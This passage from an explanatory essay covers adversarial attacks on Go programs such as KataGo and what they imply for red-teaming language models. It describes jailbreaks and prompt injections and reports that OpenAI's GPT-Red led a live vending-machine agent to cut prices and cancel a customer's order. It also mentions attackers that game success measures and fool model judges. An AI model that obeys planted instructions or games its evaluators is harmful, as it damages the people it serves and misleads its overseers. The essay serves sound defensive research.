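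*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports experiments with a related idea. The program stores positions in which its own play went most wrong and starts later self-play games from them. These positions serve a similar purpose to Wu's hand-picked ones, but the program selects them itself. The experiments included Go on a 9 by 9 board and measured how well the program then played these positions against an ordinary AlphaZero program. The original cyclic adversary needed a board of at least 12 by 12 to win with a ring, so success on the small board is weak evidence that the method would help against rings. The program can store only positions that it reaches, and large rings rarely form in self-play.

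A method called MADRID addresses the lack of variety by searching for many different situations in which a program fails, instead of refining a single best attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID as fast and training-free, in contrast to the attacks on KataGo, which required training an adversary. An attacker in Go would still have to reach these situations from an empty board, but this hardly matters for a defender, because KataGo can start its training games from any position.

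### Populations and equilibrium methods

Another proposal is to train a program against a population of opponents instead of itself, so that it can't rely on its opponent sharing its habits. Czempin and Gleave tested this in two small games. In Laser Tag, where two players move around a grid and score by tagging each other with a beam, they first trained a victim by self-play for 25 million steps. An adversary learned to beat it in fewer than 15 million steps on average. They then trained victims against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Adversaries took longer to learn to beat these victims, and generally longer still with larger populations, though the results were noisy. In the other game, Simple Push, using more than two opponents gave no significant further benefit.

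Training against $n$ opponents in this way takes $n+1$ times the computation of self-play. For KataGo's 2022 network, 20 opponents of the same size would have taken roughly 455,000 GPU-days. Smaller opponents would need less, and the KataGo adversaries show that a small network can find serious weaknesses. But opponents that differ only in their starting weights might all learn ordinary Go and never try a ring.

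Training with more elaborate populations of players has also left weaknesses. A league trains some of its members to exploit the others. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, repeatedly train a new strategy against a mixture of all the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods in the video game Street Fighter. They generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

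Training against fixed opponents may also reduce a program's overall strength. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game, the training recipe with the most games against fixed opponents did best against four outsiders, ranging from a random player to two language models. But it finished near the bottom when the trained programs played one another. None of the outsiders had trained to exploit it, so the study is better evidence of this trade-off than of protection against a new attack.

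Equilibrium-seeking methods are designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Brown's fictitious play, described at the start, provably approaches one. But *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that methods of this kind need a best response at every step, and finding one is itself a full reinforcement learning problem. For KataGo, this took hundreds of GPU-days per round and produced only approximate best responses.

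Tseng and colleagues also mention DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. DeepNash changes the learning rule so that self-play moves towards an equilibrium instead of cycling between strategies. Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so a large tree is no obstacle in itself. However, DeepNash plays without looking ahead, while KataGo gets much of its strength from search, and nobody knows how much of that strength it would keep if it used DeepNash's method.

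### Defences that change during use

All the attacks so far trained against a frozen victim. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the victim keep learning during an attack. A Go server could look for an account that keeps playing the same odd kind of game, or retrain its program after each unexpected loss. The original adversary played about a million games in training, which would be hard to hide from a server.

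This would not protect KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and practise against it in private. It might protect a closed program, but not against an attack learned elsewhere. Kellin Pelrine, for example, beat Leela Zero with a method he learned from games against KataGo.

### What researchers have tested in Go

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained a full-board Go program with any of these remedies and then trained a fresh adversary against it. The closest to a new full-board defence is the hybrid network by Ju and colleagues, which cut the original adversary's success from ring positions to 23.9%. The hybrid was no weaker in ordinary play. In 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with five seconds a move, it won 60.9% and the purely convolutional network 53.6%. Since the hybrid had no training against attacks, researchers could combine it with any of the methods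 above. They would then have to retrain an adversary against it, a test that the pure transformer and all the ring-trained versions of KataGo failed.

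## What the Go attacks imply for red-teaming

Players and developers noticed most of the known weaknesses in Go programs without using a trained adversary. Trained adversaries have found fewer, but these include the only weakness on record that lets an opponent consistently beat KataGo when it searches deeply.

### Weaknesses found by people and by machines

| Weakness | Who found it | Use by hand in a game | Remedy |
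|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders | Players | Yes, by specialists against Leela Zero | Conventional code that works out ladders for the network |
| Liberties of very large groups | Players | No record | Liberty counts in the network's input, a partial remedy |
| Flying Dagger opening | Players | Not consistently | Extra training positions |
| Dennis's columns | A researcher, by hand | No known way to reach the position | None reported |
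| Passing too early | Players against online bots, then an adversary | Yes, against a bot without search | A rule about when KataGo may pass |
| Rings | David Wu saw the misjudgement, and an adversary found the attack | Yes, even at 100,000 visits | Extra training positions, a partial remedy |
| Gift of two stones | An adversary | Only against KataGo without search | Extra training positions, which stopped the known attack |

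Once people had examples to study, they could explain nearly all of these failures, including the ones a machine had found. The possible exception is the second ring attack, from December 2023, where the adversary may have used a flaw that Kellin Pelrine couldn't see in its games.

The weaknesses differ more in how the positions arise. Ladders and the Flying Dagger come up when both sides are trying to play well, so people ran into them. Capturing a large ring requires an opponent to spend a hundred moves or more on a plan that looks hopeless until the end.

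A hand-written rule worked where a programmer could state exactly what the program should calculate or avoid. A ladder hardly branches, so ordinary code can follow it to the end. Nobody has published a comparable rule for rings. A novice can quickly learn the defence, "capture the group inside", but players can use this advice only if they can already tell which rings are in danger. A program that captured every surrounded group immediately would waste moves in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues add that hand-written remedies can't help with a flaw that nobody knows about.

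The table can't show whether people or machines are better at finding weaknesses. The human discoveries are the ones that players happened to report over many years, while the adversaries come from a few training runs by one team.

### The argument for machine search

KataGo had been public since 2019, but there is no record of anyone using the cyclic exploit before the adversary did. Wang and colleagues conclude that training attackers may be an important way to find failures that are otherwise hard to uncover.

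The gift attack supports their conclusion, because that weakness had probably gone unnoticed for years.

Ordinary use is a poor way to find such failures. Large rings rarely form in normal games, and when one does, an observer learns nothing about the weakness unless the opponent tries to capture the ring. A long record without incidents is therefore weak evidence of how a system will do against someone trying to make it fail.

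### Objections to the comparison

The comparison is unfair to people, because the adversary was trained for 2,223 GPU-days solely to beat KataGo, while hardly anyone else seems to have attacked it in an organised way. There is no record of a prize for beating it with a trick, or of a team of strong players spending months looking for one.

Wu had already seen several programs misjudge rings a year or more before the attack. If he had asked a strong player to find a way to reach those positions from an empty board, the player might have succeeded. Nobody tried this, so the history doesn't show that people were incapable of it.

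The adversary also had unusually good conditions for learning. Each victim stayed frozen until the adversary was beating it regularly, so a trick that worked would keep working long enough to be learned. The rules determined the winner of each game, and the adversary could play a game in far less time than a person needs. Someone playing eight games a day would take about 350 years to match its 1.01 million games. Players could also download a frozen KataGo, so they were limited more by how many games they could play than by access to the program.

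The clear win signal may have mattered even more. KataGo's evaluations would have discouraged a person from continuing the ring attack, but the adversary learned from final results, so a plan that looked terrible for 200 moves and then won still counted as a success.

Human judgement also guided the machine search. Michael Dennis's hand-built position had prompted the project. The team chose the series of victims and patched the pass exploit by hand so that the search would look for a different one. Adam Gleave recalled that the team later doubted the method would work against the patched program and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because some graphics chips were idle, and the win rate jumped a few days later.

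These objections show that a person could have found the cyclic exploit. Even so, a program trained to attack found a serious failure that experts had not turned into an attack in years of using Go programs, although one expert had seen part of it. This is a good reason for red teams to use trained attackers alongside human ones.

The evidence on what experts expected is also poor. The team recalled that most experts expected the attack to fail, but in another account by Gleave, about half of those who commented thought he was very unlikely to find a weakness and the rest thought one obviously existed. He regretted not surveying them beforehand. As far as he reported, neither group predicted what the weakness would be.

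### Human-robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose a robustness standard based on failures that a person would have avoided. They call a system human-robust in a given environment if an all-knowing observer could never substantially improve its results by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The person gets no hindsight, and an improvement counts only if the person achieves it consistently and on purpose.

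The idea of ordinary skill comes from patent law, where it means normal competence in a field, not genius. A tester could instead use beginners, professionals or a world champion as the standard. In Go, a substantially better result means winning a game that the program would have lost. A stricter version would also count an improvement of more than, say, five points.

Requiring the person to act on purpose excludes lucky habits, such as the unnecessary captures that sometimes protect beginners from a ring attack. Requiring consistency also excludes good moves that the person would have found as often by tossing a coin.

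The environment here is the set of opponents that an attacker could train with a reasonable amount of computing and access to the victim's network. Without this limit, no machine could pass. Tseng and colleagues, for example, imagine an almost all-powerful opponent that beats the program but resigns as soon as it detects that it is playing a human.

None of the Go programs tested meets even the weakest version of the standard. An amateur would almost always find an adequate defence. The final mistake in the bamboo-joint attack is especially easy to avoid, because KataGo fills its own last liberty when several captures are available.

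A person can recognise the right move without being able to foresee the program's error. In the 298-move game that Pelrine annotated, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move until move 189. If an all-knowing observer handed the board to an amateur shortly before then, the amateur would probably save the ring. But if asked in 2021 how KataGo might lose a won game, the same amateur would have had no particular reason to think of rings.

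A person needs to know Go to find the right move, but they need to know something about KataGo's network to predict its error. Skill at Go may mislead them, because strong human opponents don't overlook such simple dangers. Tseng and colleagues include the observer because people choosing their own moment would have to predict the program's failures or outplay it throughout. They consider predicting the failures unrealistic in many cases, and requiring people to outplay the program would make the standard useless for programs that are sometimes superhuman.

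A trained adversary can partly substitute for the all-knowing observer that no tester has. It finds positions in which the system goes wrong, and a person then checks whether the right decision was obvious. This can prove that a system isn't human-robust, but finding no such positions doesn't prove that it is, because the adversary may have missed some.

The standard also excludes mistakes that humans would make. A program could meet it and still lose every game to an adversary that sets traps no human could see, so testers concerned about such adversaries also need to measure exploitability.

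### People and machines against language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model reads while working for somebody else.

Tseng and colleagues argue that a Go program should be easier to make robust than a language model. The attacker can only make legal moves, and perfect play would be both the strongest and the safest. A language model has to handle almost any text, and making it harder to attack can mean that it also refuses legitimate requests. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be hard to exploit, so they thought a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. But they acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

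Human-robustness applies fairly well to some of these attacks. Most people would ignore an email telling them to send private files to a stranger, so a model working as an office assistant would fail the standard if it obeyed. As in Go, a tester who knows this still doesn't know which emails the model will obey. Comparing the model with people is less useful when an attack would also fool a careful person.

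In one comparison, people found failures in language models that automated search missed, the opposite of what happened with KataGo. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using several automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time despite having only limited information and feedback.

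This compares a large crowd with a single automated method and counts the crowd as successful if any member succeeds. It shows that the automated search alone would have missed failures that people could find, but not that a typical participant was better than the machine or that people cost less per successful attack.

Nasr and colleagues use the history of security research to explain the difference. In computer security, people find most of the best attacks, except where the task is a fairly simple search, such as guessing passwords. With image classifiers, algorithms that need little computation find attacks far better than any human does. Nasr and colleagues consider attacks on language models closer to computer security. KataGo seems closer to the image classifiers, because an attacker can try a huge number of games and a program can score every one.

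Another study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time on a set of red-teaming challenges, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Only 3 to 5% of users automated anything, and those who did may have been more skilled to begin with. The study recommends combining human creativity with automation. In its own data, however, purely automated approaches succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed ones 63.1%, so combining them is justified only if people find failures that automation misses.

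By July 2026, machines far outperformed human attackers in at least one setting. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. They tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

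The 13% doesn't contradict the 100% reported by Nasr and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, while the 100% is the combined result of a whole crowd. The targets and scenarios also differed.

GPT-Red's advantage seems to come largely from training and practice. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write an attack without trying it. It did much better once it could query the target and revise its attempts. GPT-Red could also do this, and it had trained against many of OpenAI's earlier models. On ten separate tests involving theft of simulated data, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tests, but only GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones.

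The KataGo adversary also succeeded because it practiced against its victim. But training GPT-Red took about as much computation as one of OpenAI's recent production models used for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The original cyclic attack took about a tenth of the computation used to train KataGo, though the two comparisons aren't equivalent because OpenAI's excludes the target's earlier training.

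People still decided what GPT-Red should look for. The competition supplied the scenarios and goals, much as the Go team had set its adversary the goal of winning games against one program. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Outside researchers also independently found one of GPT-Red's most effective kinds of attack at about the same time. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside automated red-teaming.

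*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes manual testing for its limited coverage. People can find important failures, but they explore only a small part of the possible inputs, and others have trouble reproducing their work. A program that can make many attempts and record them all reduces both problems.

### Training the attacker

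Testers who can make a fixed copy of their system should train an attacker against it. In Go, this produced attacks that strong players hadn't found. The system's developer is in a better position to do this than an outsider, because the developer has earlier versions that can serve as easier opponents at the start and can turn off any safeguards that would slow the search.

An attack found in a simulation can work on the real system. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

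Testing a copy can also make the real system look more vulnerable than it is. The real system may have filters, monitoring or limits on repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues say that their tests leave out such safeguards and therefore overstate the success of real attackers. A tester should therefore attack the complete system as well.

Red-teaming needs more than one attacker, because training rewards an attacker for using whatever already works. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers also did worse against other models if the defender hadn't learned alongside them during training. Training against several different defenders produced more varied attacks. The Go researchers found the gift attack by starting from an earlier snapshot of the adversary, before it had specialised in rings.

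A failed attempt to find an exploit is hard to interpret, since the original adversary also made little progress against Go programs using deep search until late in its training. Testers can reduce the risk of giving up too early by doing several runs from different starting points, but no number of failed runs proves that a system is safe.

### Searching again after a repair

If the team had stopped testing after patching the pass attack, it would have missed the much more serious cyclic exploit. An attack that is easy to find can hide others, because once an adversary wins with it, training does little to push it toward other attacks.

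The computation needed can grow quickly as testers repeat the process. The second search used about a hundred times as much as the first. A repair can also introduce a new weakness, as the pass patch did with positions involving seki. Testers who keep the old version can check with little effort, as Wang and colleagues did, that a new attack isn't just exploiting the repair.

### Judging a defence by fresh attacks

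The original adversary won none of 400 games against the May 2023 KataGo network at 1,600 visits a move. The retrained adversary won nearly half its games against the same network, even at 4,096 visits. A tester who reran only the original attack would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Defences for language models have failed in the same way. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attackers to a success rate near zero. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, the success rate was 2% in the original report, which used a standard set of attacks, and 96% with an adapted attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tests with standard attacks can also overstate the security of Google's models, since a real attacker who knows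 about a defence will probably adjust to it.

For this reason, the results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, need careful reading. OpenAI reports that the model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack comes in the user's own message. In a repeat of the 2025 competition's scenarios, where GPT-Red could query the model, attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. On the strongest attacks and the kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although some of the apparent failures were grading errors.

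These are large improvements over earlier models, and tests with withheld attacks are much better evidence than a rerun of familiar ones. But GPT-Red had finished its training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. It could adjust individual attacks to GPT-5.6 but hadn't learned from long practice against that model. In Go, attackers broke each defence through this kind of further practice. The human attacks from 2025 also all failed against GPT-5.6, but they were written for older models.

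Old attacks are worth keeping. After the cyclic adversary was retrained, its win rate against the 2022 KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%. The newest attacker may therefore miss an old weakness that a later update has brought back. Rerunning the old attacker would catch it with little effort.

### Having experts read the results

An automated attacker optimises for the test's measure of success, which may differ from what the tester intended. This happened even in Go, where the rules define a win. One adversary learned to prolong its games until they reached the move limit, and players disputed whether the pass exploit counted as a real win.

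Attacks on language models are harder to score than attacks on Go programs, because somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many testers leave this to another model. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these judges too, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used model judges and automatic detectors, but says human evaluation would have been preferable. It notes that, for some goals, judging whether the result was really harmful takes specialist knowledge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends regular human checks, especially for high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks and biology.

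Experts can also show how far a failure extends, as Pelrine did by beating Leela Zero, which the adversary rarely beat.

An expert can describe a failure correctly without knowing its cause. KataGo plainly misjudged cyclic groups, but the most popular explanation, that its convolutional network was the cause, turned out to be incomplete. Expert time is also limited, so testers have to choose which of an attacker's successes to examine, and they could miss a new kind of failure among the rest.

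### Reporting what an attack cost

A win rate alone doesn't say how worried to be, since an attacker with unlimited resources could eventually beat almost anything. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness by the computation an attacker needs. For a victim $\pi$, they define the robustness at level $p$ as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min \{\, C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

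Here $\alpha$ is an adversary that uses no more computation per move than the victim, and $C(\alpha)$ is the computation used to train it. At $p = 0.25$, for example, the adversary has to win at least 75% of its games.

Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment gives only an upper bound on this minimum. At $p = 0.5$, the victim's own training is always a trivial upper bound, because an attacker who repeats it gets an equal opponent, which should win half the games. An attack is informative when it takes much less training than the victim did.

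Reporting an attack's compute only as a share of its victim's training compute can be misleading. The original cyclic adversary used 10% as much compute as its victim's training, and the adversary that beat the May 2024 network used 9%. The share fell even though the attack's compute rose from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days, because KataGo's own training compute had nearly doubled. The attack on the transformer used 467% of its victim's training compute, mainly because the transformer had trained so briefly. Testers should also report the absolute compute and say whether it includes the training of any earlier adversary they started from.

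Forecasts of how much compute an attack will need are even less reliable. In 2023, Wang and colleagues extrapolated by eye from their retraining curve and guessed that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days. A year later, the adversary with the larger ring won 75% of games against a newer, better-defended network at the same number of visits, after 1,448 total GPU-days of retraining.
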